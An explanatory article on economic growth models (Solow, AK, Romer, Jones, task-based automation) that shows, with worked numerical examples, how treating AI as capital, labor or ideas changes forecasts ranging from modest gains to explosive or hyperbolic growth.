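# AI as ideas, capital or labor in economic growth models

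## How economies grow in standard models

A growth model is a small set of equations describing how much an economy produces and how that amount changes from year to year. Economists have used such models since the 1950s, largely to explain why output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years (Charles Jones, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, 2021). More recently, they have used the same equations to study how artificial intelligence would affect growth. Their results range from a modest one-time gain to growth so fast that output becomes infinite within a finite time.

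Much of that spread comes from where economists put AI in their equations. They can treat it as extra labor, as capital, meaning machines that somebody has to build and that wear out, or as ideas, which everyone can use at once. Growth models treated labor, capital and ideas differently long before anyone added AI.

### Output from capital and labor

A production function states how much output, Y, an economy gets from its capital K (buildings, machines, computers), its labor L and its stock of ideas A (designs, methods, programs). The most common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

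Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

If A = 1 and α = 1/3, an economy with 800 machines and 100 workers produces 200 units a year, or 2 per worker.

If the machines and the workers both double, output doubles too, from 200 units to 400. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Capital on its own has diminishing returns. With the same 100 workers, doubling the machines to 1,600 raises output only to 252 units, and doubling them again to 3,200 raises it to 317. The first 800 extra machines add 52 units and the next 1,600 add only 65, because each worker has more machines to look after.

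The exponent α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. Under competition, the owner of a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, here 1/12 of a unit. The owners of the 800 machines therefore earn about 67 units, a third of the total, and the workers get the other 133.

How easily can machines stand in for workers? The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5; if they use 20 percent more, σ is 2. Above one, capital and labor are gross substitutes, and below one they are gross complements. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at exactly one. To vary it, economists use the constant-elasticity (CES) function:

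Y = A · [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The choice of σ hardly matters for small changes and matters enormously for large ones. Start with one unit of capital, one of labor and one of output, keep α at 1/3 as the weight on capital, and multiply capital by a hundred while labor stays put:

| σ | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.64 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 83% |
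| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 98% |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of capital can lift output above 1.5, because labor is the bottleneck. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, puts today's σ at one or lower. A model with σ above one therefore describes an economy unlike today's, and anyone using one should explain why σ would change.

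### Why saving alone does not keep an economy growing

Capital grows when people invest part of output, and shrinks as machines wear out. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate δ, its law of motion is:

yearly change in K = s · Y − δ · K

Suppose the small economy saves 20 percent of its 200 units of output, loses 4 percent of its 800 machines a year and has a population that grows by 1 percent. It invests 40 units and loses 32 machines, so it gains 8 machines, a 1 percent increase that is just enough to equip the new workers. Machines per worker stay at 8 and output per worker stays at 2, so total output grows but average income does not.

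If the saving rate doubles to 40 percent, investment jumps to 80 and the capital stock grows by 6 percent in the first year, so output per worker starts to rise by about 1.7 percent a year. Each further machine adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast, so eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines and equipping new workers. Output per worker then stops growing, with each worker using 22.6 machines to produce 2.83 units, a one-time gain in output of 41 percent.

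This is the central result of Solow (1956), *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, although Solow measured output net of depreciation. In the long run the economy grows at the rate of its labor force, whatever the saving rate. Lasting growth in output per person requires a rising A, and any rise in A comes from outside Solow's model.

Solow also described an economy that is so productive and saves so much that capital and income per head rise without limit, and another so unproductive that income per head falls forever. The first can occur when σ is above one, but a σ above one doesn't guarantee it. In the CES function with σ at 2, α at 1/3 and A at 1, an extra machine adds at least 1/9 of a unit of output, however many machines there are. At a saving rate of 20 percent, that minimum yields 0.022 units of new capital per machine each year, less than the 0.05 needed to offset wear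 and population growth, so growth per worker still stops. At a saving rate of 60 percent, it yields 0.067 units, and growth per worker never stops.

The AK model removes diminishing returns altogether by setting α to one:

Y = A · K, so growth rate of Y = s · A − δ

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In the small economy, 800 machines made 200 units, so A is 0.25. With 20 percent saving, output grows by 1 percent a year, as before. With 40 percent saving, it grows by 6 percent a year indefinitely. The saving rates, wear and starting output match the Solow example. Only the exponent on capital differs, and this change turns the one-time gain from higher saving into a permanently higher growth rate.

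Setting α, the exponent on capital, to exactly one is a strong assumption, and a critic can fairly object that no real economy meets it. But an α close to one still allows a great deal of growth. In a Solow economy with α at 0.95, doubling the saving rate eventually multiplies output per worker by 2^19, about half a million, before growth stops. Critics who dismiss a forecast of fast growth as "only a level effect" therefore need to work out how large that effect is.

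### Ideas and increasing returns

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, instead distinguished ideas from everything else. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) defines a good as rival if one person's use of it prevents another person from using it, and as nonrival if it does not. A truck is rival, and so is a skill, since a person who can add cannot do sums in two offices at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. The truck's design is nonrival. It is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy. A patent or a lock on the file can still keep people from using it, and Romer treats this "excludability" as a separate matter that depends on law and technology.

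Romer's example is a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes 2 trillion, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the total to 4 million megabytes without any new engineering, because it uses the same design. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made a 30-megabyte drive in the same factories. Doubling all the inputs, to two factories, 200 workers and 20,000 hours of design work, would therefore triple the output to 6 million megabytes.

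The production function has increasing returns to scale in people, machines and ideas together. The exponents on K and L add up to one, so doubling people and machines doubles output with the ideas already known. Any increase in A raises output further.

To make every worker more productive with computers, an economy needs a computer for each of them, but a spreadsheet program, once written, can serve any number of people. Adding workers therefore leaves less capital for each one without reducing the ideas each can use. This is why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, A, and not on ideas per person, as Jones (2019) stresses in *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work.

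In the small economy, the owners of machines received 67 units and the workers 133, which used up all 200 and left nothing to pay an inventor. Romer solves this problem by giving inventors market power. They hold patents, charge more than their costs, and do research to earn the profit.

### How many researchers does growth need?

If A matters so much, its own law of motion matters too. Economists call it the ideas production function, and with R for research input and θ for a constant it reads:

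growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is one, but less than doubles it if λ is below one, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows.

Romer's model is the case λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate of A is θ · R. A constant number of researchers sustains growth forever because their productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. Twice as many researchers would make the economy grow twice as fast. (Romer measured R by the human capital in research, not the number of researchers.) The AK model sustains growth in the same way, with machines in place of ideas. Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the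 model." He kept the assumption because it was convenient and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

The evidence counts against models in which β is zero. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that growth in the industrial economies had not risen with research effort as these models require. Later data on computer chips show this more clearly. The density of transistors on a chip rose by a steady 35 percent or so a year from the early 1970s, but Jones's 2021 survey reports that by the end of the period the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep up that pace. If β were zero, that increase in effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold.

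So Jones let β be positive. Suppose A initially grows by 2 percent a year in both models and the number of researchers never changes. After a century, technology is 7.4 times its original level in Romer's model and 1.9 times in Jones's model with β = 3, where growth has slowed to 0.29 percent a year. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth in Jones's model keeps slowing toward zero but never reaches it.

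What does sustain it is a growing number. Let researchers be a fixed share of the population, so that R grows at the population growth rate n. Then R^λ grows at λ · n, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ divided by A^β, and it can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of that fraction grow at the same pace:

λ · n = β · (growth rate of A), so growth rate of A = (λ/β) · n

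The economy converges to this rate. If A grows faster, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and A's growth slows. If A grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. These are called semi-endogenous growth models. Jones (1995) concluded that, although people inside the model do the research, long-run growth depends only on parameters that economists usually take as given, including population growth.

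The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology rises in the long run when research input rises by 1 percent. Economists estimate it by comparing research effort with productivity, and Jones (2021) uses a value of 1/3. At this value, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by about 0.33 percent a year.

The ratio of one third depends on where A appears in the production function. Jones (2021) applies A to labor alone, as Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α), so income per person grows as fast as A in the long run. If A multiplies everything, as in Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), better technology also draws in more capital, and income per person grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as A. Using one third in this second form would give growth of 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33, so the modeler has to convert the ratio to 2/9 to describe the same economy.

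Either way the result is far below the 2 percent that Americans are used to. Jones explains the gap by changes that cannot go on forever. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s, he attributes about 0.3 to population growth, 0.7 to a rising share of people in research, 0.5 to education, and smaller amounts to a better allocation of talent and more people in work. He describes this as a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the split between research and population depends on the assumed one third. The conclusion that these changes must end is more certain than the exact figures, because time in school is limited by the length of a life and the share of people in research cannot exceed 100 percent.

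Such changes have level effects, like the higher saving rate in Solow's model, but these can take a very long time to play out. If a country permanently doubles the share of its people in research, with λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1 percent, growth in A jumps from 0.33 to 0.67 percent. By the half-life formula in Jones (2021), it is still 0.5 percent 40 years later. Growth eventually returns to 0.33 percent, with technology 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. An economist with only the first few decades of data could easily mistake the temporary rise in growth for a permanent one.

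### Three shapes of growth

In the AK model and the two models of ideas, growth depends on how the yearly change in a stock, of capital or ideas, varies with the stock's size. If the change is proportional to the stock, growth is exponential. If it rises less than proportionally, the growth rate falls, as in Solow's model or in Jones's with a constant number of researchers. If it rises more than proportionally, the growth rate increases without limit.

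In the equations below output starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate g, and t is the number of years.

Exponential growth has a constant rate: Y = e^(g·t).

Double-exponential growth has a rate that itself rises exponentially, at some rate h: Y = exp[(g/h) · (e^(h·t) − 1)].

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with output. In the simplest case, the growth rate is g · Y, where Y is output. If output starts at 1, the solution is Y = 1/(1 − g·t).

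Here are the values with g and h both at 2 percent:

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

After 25 years the two accelerating paths are almost impossible to tell apart, so a forecaster with noisy data could fit either, even though one of them ends 25 years later.

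Double-exponential growth requires something outside the feedback loop to keep growing. Trammell and Korinek get it from an AK economy in which A grows at a constant rate, so machines build more machines ever faster. Romer's model also produces it if the number of researchers grows exponentially, which is another reason economists moved away from β = 0. Output becomes huge but remains finite at every date.

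In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as output rises, without any outside push. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the yearly change in output Y as proportional to Y^c, with c above one. The date when output becomes infinite is very sensitive to c. With growth starting at 2 percent, it moves from year 50 at c = 2, the value used in the table, to year 500 at c = 1.1. A model in which output goes to infinity can therefore still allow several centuries of fairly ordinary growth.

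Using a hyperbolic growth equation doesn't require believing that output can become infinite. The equation describes a feedback loop until something else limits growth, as something eventually would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research group Forethought, describes AI that improves itself, where the loop is expected to end once each round of improvement can't get any shorter. The useful question about a hyperbolic path is how far output gets before the equation fails.

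### Explosive growth and stagnation

"Explosive growth" has two meanings in this literature, and authors do not always say which they intend. One refers to how fast output grows. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, use the term for growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu add the condition that output must exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so a quick rebound after a disaster doesn't count.

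The other meaning of "explosive growth" refers to the shape of the growth path. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls growth explosive when it is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. This includes both double-exponential and hyperbolic growth, though other authors use the term only for hyperbolic growth.

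An economy can meet one definition but not the other. An AK economy with A = 1, a saving rate of 40 percent and depreciation of 5 percent grows by 35 percent a year forever. It is explosive by speed but not by shape, because its growth rate never rises. The hyperbolic path in the table is explosive by shape from the start, but its growth doesn't reach 30 percent a year until year 47, three years before the path goes to infinity. The double-exponential path reaches that rate around year 130. Two economists using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same model, with the same numbers, predicts explosive growth by 2060, and both be correct.

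"Stagnation" has the same problem. It most often means that growth falls to zero, which is how Almeida and colleagues use the word when they discuss a world whose population stops growing and then shrinks. It can also mean that income falls below the path it would have followed had nothing changed. If a new technology raises income by half overnight in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, and growth then stops for good, the economy has stagnated in the first sense, but income stays above its old path for 20 years. If income instead drops by a fifth and growth then resumes at 2 percent, the economy has stagnated only in the second sense, and people are a fifth poorer in every later year than they would have been.

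## How to tell what role AI plays in a model

Economists disagree on what to call AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) classifies AI that outperforms people as capital, because firms own it, it wears out and it earns no wage. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls much the same technology "artificial labour", because it does work that people would otherwise do. A reader cannot tell from either name how fast the economy will grow. Ownership determines who receives the income from AI, but it affects growth only through what the owners do with that income, such as how much they save.

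A reader should therefore ignore the label, find the variable that stands for AI in the equations, and ask four questions about it:

1. Is it rival?
2. What law of motion makes it grow?
3. Does it add to human labor, replace it or multiply what it produces?
4. Does it help to make goods, ideas or both?

### What to look for in the equations

"AI" can mean a program or the machines that run it, and only the machines are rival. Jones and Tonetti (2019) note in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that one trained driving algorithm can steer one car or a million cars at once. But each car still needs its own computer. A reader can tell which kind of AI a model contains by doubling all the people and other machines in it while holding the AI fixed. If output doubles, the AI is nonrival. If output rises by less, the AI is rival, because the same amount of it is spread across more people and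 machines.

The law of motion is usually a separate equation, often a page or two after the production function. AI may grow because people invest part of output in it or because researchers improve it, or it may grow at a rate the author picks. Some models have no such equation, and the author instead raises the level of AI once.

A model's production function, rather than its rule for how AI grows, determines how AI affects workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for example, "AI capital" accumulates from unconsumed output, as physical capital does, and under that same rule it can either substitute for workers or complement them. If the production function contains a sum such as L + N, where L is human labor and N is the number of AI workers, AI adds to labor. If it contains a product such as A · L, AI multiplies labor. If L is absent, AI has replaced people altogether.

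In that last case AI may have no symbol of its own. Philip Trammell, in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, said the usual way to model full automation is to take Jones's growth model and replace the Ls with Ks. Erdil and Besiroglu do this in their first model, which has no AI variable. Output depends only on ideas and capital, and the economy pays for research out of output.

The answer to the fourth question depends on whether AI appears in the production function, the ideas production function or both. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone could speed up growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. A model with AI only in the equation for goods excludes by assumption any feedback from AI to new technology.

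### Three short equations

In this table, M is the stock of AI machines and N is the number of AI workers. In the last column, AI is software, so it is part of A.

| | AI as capital | AI as labor | AI as ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Y = A · (K+M)^α · L^(1−α) | Y = A · K^α · (L+N)^(1−α) | Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α) |
| Rival? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law of motion | yearly change in M = s · Y − δ · M, with s the share of output invested in AI | N grows at a rate set outside the model | growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β) |
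| Effect on human labor | Multiplies its output, with diminishing returns | Adds to it | Multiplies its output |
| Makes | Goods | Goods | Goods |

In the small economy with 800 machines, 100 workers and 200 units of output, adding 800 AI machines raises output to 252, adding 100 AI workers raises it to 317, and software that doubles A raises it to 400. Before any AI arrived, one more human worker would have added 1.33 units. That rises to 1.68 with the AI machines and 2.67 with the software, but falls to 1.06 with the AI workers, because twice as many workers now share the same machines. Trammell and Korinek compare adding AI workers to immigration by people with the same skills as the natives, where wages recover once the capital stock has caught up.

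These are only the immediate effects. The paths soon diverge, because the machines wear out and need replacing while the software stays in use at no further cost.

### Labels that mislead

The most common trap is "AI labor" that grows like capital. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model has digital workers in the place where human workers would normally stand. With f for the share of investment that goes to AI and p for the price of one AI worker, their number changes like this:

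yearly change in N = s · f · Y / p − δ · N

This is capital's law of motion with a price in it. If the small economy invests 40 units, puts half of that into AI and pays 8 units per AI worker, it gets 2.5 new workers this year. They raise output, so the economy can buy slightly more next year. The supply of human workers doesn't respond to investment this way. Once AI workers far outnumber people, nearly every input comes from investment. The exponents on those inputs, α and 1−α, sum to one, so the economy grows like the AK model. If N instead grew at a fixed 3 percent a year, the same production function would give Solow's result, with output growing at 3 percent in the long run whatever the saving rate.

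*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* explicitly describes artificial labor as labor-like in production but capital-like in accumulation. However, it uses a single stock for both the quantity and the quality of AI. Another machine adds only its own capacity, while a better program can improve every machine that runs it, so the stock is partly rival and partly nonrival. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* separates quantity from quality by defining AI labor as computing power times software efficiency, so a reader can ask the four questions about each factor separately.

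AI can also be called "capital" in a model that gives it the properties of an idea. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as a form of capital, yet the properties it lists include serving millions of users at little extra cost, which is how Romer described an idea. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives AI a capital symbol, K_AI, along with increasing returns to scale. A reader who relied on the symbol alone would wrongly expect the diminishing returns of ordinary machines.

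Other models have no law of motion for AI. Almeida and colleagues found that authors generally include AI as a tool that makes research more efficient, without an equation for how the tool improves. Almeida and colleagues propose three models to fill the gap. The omission can change the long-run growth rate, because "AI raises research productivity" can describe either a one-time gain or a continuing one. Suppose λ = 1, β = 3 and the population grows by 1 percent a year. If AI doubles θ, the constant in the ideas production function, just once, the effect is the same as doubling the share of people in research. Growth in A speeds up for a time and then returns to 0.33 percent a year. If AI instead keeps improving, so that θ rises by 5 percent every year, growth in A settles at (1 + 5)/3 = 2 percent a year.

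*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by contrast, has a law of motion for AI, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is research labor. Dividing both sides by A gives the ideas production function with θ set to one, so the paper treats AI as ideas.

### Is a better computer capital or labor?

Even with the equations in view, economists have long puzzled over whether some improvements augment capital or labor. Many models take the form Y = F(b_K · K, b_L · L), where b_K measures the productivity of capital and b_L that of labor. A rise in b_K is capital-augmenting, since it has the same effect as having more machines, and a rise in b_L is labor-augmenting. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask whether a better computer is capital-augmenting, like owning two old computers, or labor-augmenting, like giving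 its user more hours in the day.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, list Kotlikoff and Sachs, Graetz and Michaels, and Nordhaus among those who modeled automation as capital-augmenting, and Bessen as someone who modeled it as labor-augmenting. They object to both approaches because a higher b_K always raises wages, and a higher b_L does too unless σ is smaller than the capital share, a value lower than most estimates of σ. But their own earlier research had found that robots reduced local employment and wages.

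Jones and Tonetti split work into tasks, each of which either a machine or a person can do. A better computer is better at the tasks that computers already do, so it augments capital. It doesn't make people better at the tasks they still do, although their wages can rise because the two kinds of task complement each other. Giving computers *additional* tasks has almost the opposite effect on b_K and b_L.

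### What automating more tasks does

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive that effect from a simple task model. Machines do a fraction m of all tasks and people do the rest. One machine or one worker produces one unit of a task, and firms spread each evenly over its tasks. If the whole set of tasks counts as one, each automated task gets K/m machines and each manual task gets L/(1−m) workers. The CES function combines them, with σ now the elasticity of substitution between tasks and ρ = (σ−1)/σ as before:

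Y = A · [m · (K/m)^ρ + (1−m) · (L/(1−m))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the terms in m gives:

Y = A · [m^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−m)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This has the form F(b_K · K, b_L · L), with

b_K = (1/m)^(1/(1−σ)) and b_L = (1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is below one, the tasks are complements and both exponents are positive. A rise in m then lowers b_K and raises b_L, so automation is labor-augmenting and capital-depleting.

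With σ at 0.5 the formulas reduce to b_K = 1/m² and b_L = 1/(1−m)². Here is the economy with 800 machines, 100 workers and A = 1 as automation goes from half of all tasks to three quarters:

| | Half automated | Three quarters automated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per automated task | 1,600 | 1,067 |
| Workers per manual task | 200 | 400 |
| b_K | 4 | 1.78 |
| b_L | 4 | 16 |
| Output | 356 | 753 |
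| Labor's share of income | 89% | 47% |
| Wage | 3.16 | 3.54 |

(The numbers per task exceed the totals because all the tasks together count as one.)

Workers used to cover half the tasks and now cover a quarter. Each manual task gets twice as much labor, and half as many manual tasks can hold up production, so b_L quadruples. Machines now cover one and a half times as many tasks, with two thirds as many machines on each, so b_K falls by more than half.

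Leaving out that fall is a serious mistake. Raising b_L from 4 to 16 while keeping b_K at 4 would give output of about 1,070 and a wage of 7.11, twice the wage in the table. Doubling the productivity of every machine while half the tasks remain manual raises output only from 356 to 376.

Automating more tasks raises output only while each automated task has more capital than each manual task has labor, or K/m > L/(1−m), as Aghion and colleagues point out. With 100 machines instead of 800, raising the automated share of tasks from half to three quarters would cut output from 200 to 160, so no sensible firm would do it.

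The result also depends on σ being below one. With σ at 2, b_K equals m and b_L equals 1−m, so the same step raises b_K from 0.5 to 0.75 and halves b_L from 0.5 to 0.25. Automation then augments capital and depletes labor. When σ is exactly one, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas and m takes the place of α, so automation raises the exponent on capital. In such a model, AI may be a change in α rather than a stock or a multiplier.

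Acemoglu and Restrepo's equations are the same as those above when every machine and every worker is equally productive. They write that automation does not correspond to any combination of factor-augmenting improvements, but the disagreement is over the word "improvements", because one of the two terms gets worse. They show that automation lowers labor's share of income whatever σ is, and that it also lowers wages if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace.

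US data fit the pattern for complements. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in the private business sector, b_L grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, while b_K fell by 1.0 percent a year. Firms spread machines over many more tasks in that period, which would explain the fall, since machines clearly did not get worse. In the computer industry, b_K rose by 9.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, which could mean that machines improved faster than firms spread them over new tasks. The evidence is indirect because b_K is what remains after accounting for everything else, so it includes any error in the measured capital stock.

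The task model also assumes that a firm can automate one task without affecting the others. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to write an email explaining an argument and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. A task model would count the email as automated and predict a productivity gain, but there is none until AI can also handle the call. If much work is like this, the gains from AI will come later and more suddenly than task models predict.

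## When AI is accumulated like machines

In the simplest case, AI is another kind of machine. It follows the same law of motion as other capital, so K can stand for all machines, including AI. Growth then depends mainly on how well these machines substitute for people.

### AI that complements labor

In an economy where technology makes workers more productive, output is Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α), with A growing by 2 percent a year in this example. Capital grows at the rate s · Y/K − δ. This rate is constant only if Y/K is constant, so capital and output must grow at the same rate. Under this production function, that happens only when both grow as fast as A·L. Neither the saving rate nor the quality of the machines affects this long-run growth rate.

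Suppose AI makes every machine twice as productive. With α at 1/3, output rises by 26 percent at once. People invest part of the extra output in more machines, so the gain eventually reaches 41 percent, as much as doubling the saving rate would add in Solow's model. After that, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year, as before.

Machines that improve every year could do better in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where a yearly improvement of 3 percent would permanently add 1.5 percentage points to growth. When σ is below one, labor is the bottleneck, so the effect fades and growth falls back to the growth rate of A·L. Trammell and Korinek therefore argue that as long as σ is no higher than one, lasting growth requires labor-augmenting technology, which has advanced by about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

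### AI that replaces labor

At the other extreme, a machine can do anything a worker can, and output is a sum:

Y = A · K + b_L · L

Here A is what one machine makes in a year and b_L is what one person makes. Putting this into capital's law of motion and dividing by K gives

growth rate of K = s · A − δ + s · b_L · L / K

The last term is the saving that comes out of human work. It shrinks toward zero as the machines multiply, which leaves s · A − δ, the AK growth rate.

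The number s · A − δ can be negative. In the small economy with 800 machines and 100 workers, one more machine added 1/12 of a unit of output and one more worker added 1.33. If AI makes machines and workers perfect substitutes at those values, output is still 200. With 20 percent saving and 4 percent depreciation, s · A − δ is then −2.3 percent. Saving from workers' output keeps the number of machines growing for a while, but growth stops at 1,143 machines, with output only 14 percent higher.

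Growth continues forever only if A is greater than δ/s, which is 0.2 in this example:

| Yearly output per machine (A) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 36% |

With A at 0.5, output jumps to 533 units and grows by 7 percent in the first year, after which growth slows toward 6 percent. Labor's share of income falls from 25 percent at the start to about 1 percent after 50 years. Wages stay at 1.33 throughout, while output grows.

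If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, output per machine falls as machines accumulate, but only to a floor, which was 1/9 of a unit in the earlier CES example. The general formula for the floor is A · α^(σ/(σ−1)), which replaces A in the growth formula. With A at 3, α at 1/3 and the same saving and depreciation rates, long-run growth is 16 percent under perfect substitution and 2.7 percent when σ is 2, and there is no long-run growth when σ is 1.5.

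Workers do much better when capital is an imperfect substitute for labor. When capital alone drives growth in the CES economy, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. If output per worker rises a hundredfold, the wage rises tenfold at σ = 2 and 2.5-fold at σ = 5, but not at all under perfect substitution.

Labor's share falls toward zero in all these growing economies, but Trammell and Korinek describe another in which it does not. Suppose machines can build machines without human help, while making consumer goods still requires both people and machines, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. If the capital stock grows by 6 percent a year and α is 1/3, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because σ must be exactly one in consumer goods production.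 If σ is lower, consumption growth again depends on labor-augmenting technology, and if it is higher, labor's share falls to zero.

### Machines that keep improving

So far A has been constant. If it rises at a steady rate g, capital grows at s · A − δ and output at s · A − δ + g, and both rates keep climbing because A does. Starting from output of 1, output after t years is

Y = exp[(s · A₀/g) · (e^(g·t) − 1) − δ · t + g · t]

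where A₀ is the starting value of A. With 20 percent saving, 4 percent depreciation and machines that improve by 2 percent a year, the economy develops like this:

| Year | Output per machine | Growth rate of output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 3% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 12% | 27 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 35% | 1.2 million |

This is double-exponential growth. Without the improvement in machines, output after a century would be 2.7.

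Research might also speed this up by shifting toward machines. As long as labor is the bottleneck, inventors earn most by making workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek point out that once capital can replace labor, it usually pays to improve only the machines, so g itself may rise.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), called growth of this kind a supply-side singularity. It requires capital to be a gross substitute for labor and to keep getting more productive. Despite the name, output stays finite at every date as long as the improvement is steady. Nordhaus noted that if the substitution is imperfect, wages rise rapidly along with output. He tested for such a takeoff and found no sign that it had begun.

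*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve because the economy produces more, and not just with the passage of time. Performing a task generates data that make machines better at it, and firms give the task to machines once that is cheaper than paying people. With a fixed capital stock, the last stage of automation is slow. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, so each doubling of the elapsed time cuts it by roughly the same fraction. People keep many tasks that machines could do, because people are still cheaper.

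People may even keep some tasks forever. Machine productivity depends on data with an exponent η, and a low η means steeply diminishing returns. When data about one task are of no use for any other, machines eventually take over every task if σ between tasks is at most 1/η. Complementarity between tasks helps because the economy must still do the tasks it has little data on, which produces the missing data. If σ is above 1/η, capital can concentrate in the tasks that already have the most data. If data about one task also help with others, and these links connect the whole economy, machines eventually take over every task whatever the value of σ.

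Once people can also invest in more capital, Farboodi and colleagues find that output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. A simplified version shows why. Machines do everything, so Y = A · K, and A = D^η, where D is the stock of data and grows by Y each year. If machines do not wear out, K is the saved fraction of all past output, so it grows in proportion to D. Output, and therefore the yearly addition to data, is then proportional to D^(1+η), which meets the condition for hyperbolic growth whenever η is above zero.

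Output can still take a long time to become infinite. In the simplified version, if output initially grows by 2 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 150 years when η is 0.5 and after 550 years when η is 0.1.

Unlike Nordhaus's singularity, this one doesn't require capital and labor to be gross substitutes across the economy along the way. The two are perfect substitutes within each task, and automation extends this to the entire economy. Workers also fare worse, since long-run wages stagnate while output explodes.

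### Limits from natural resources

A common objection is that machines need land, energy and minerals, which nobody can accumulate. Suppose production is Cobb-Douglas in machines and a fixed stock of natural resources W, and full automation has removed the need for labor:

Y = A · K^α · W^(1−α)

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, while W doesn't grow at all. This gives

growth rate of Y = growth rate of A + α · (growth rate of Y)

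and therefore

growth rate of Y = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

Long-run output growth equals technology growth divided by the income share of inputs that people cannot accumulate. Before automation, with a constant population, these inputs are labor and natural resources. Together they earn about two thirds of income, so technology growth of 1 percent a year yields output growth of 1.5 percent. If automation leaves natural resources as the only fixed input, with a share of 5 percent, the same technology growth yields output growth of 20 percent a year.

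When the model includes resources, steady technical progress gives exponential rather than double-exponential growth, and the saving rate no longer affects the long-run growth rate. But the limit on growth is still 20 percent a year, so resources do not rule out fast growth in this model.

The economy can take a very long time to reach this long-run rate of 20 percent, though. Suppose people save 20 percent of their income, 4 percent of machines wear out each year, and the newly automated economy produces 0.25 units of output per machine. Growth starts at only 2 percent and rises to 4.6 percent after 50 years, 8 percent after 100 years and 14 percent after 200 years. If the economy instead starts at 2 units per machine, growth begins at 35 percent and slows toward 20. A forecast for the next few decades therefore depends much more on how productive the first machines are than on the resource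 share.

Trammell and Korinek put today's resource share at under 5 percent, with no clear upward trend. They add that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the earth in sunlight. They also say that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so enough energy would make them available.

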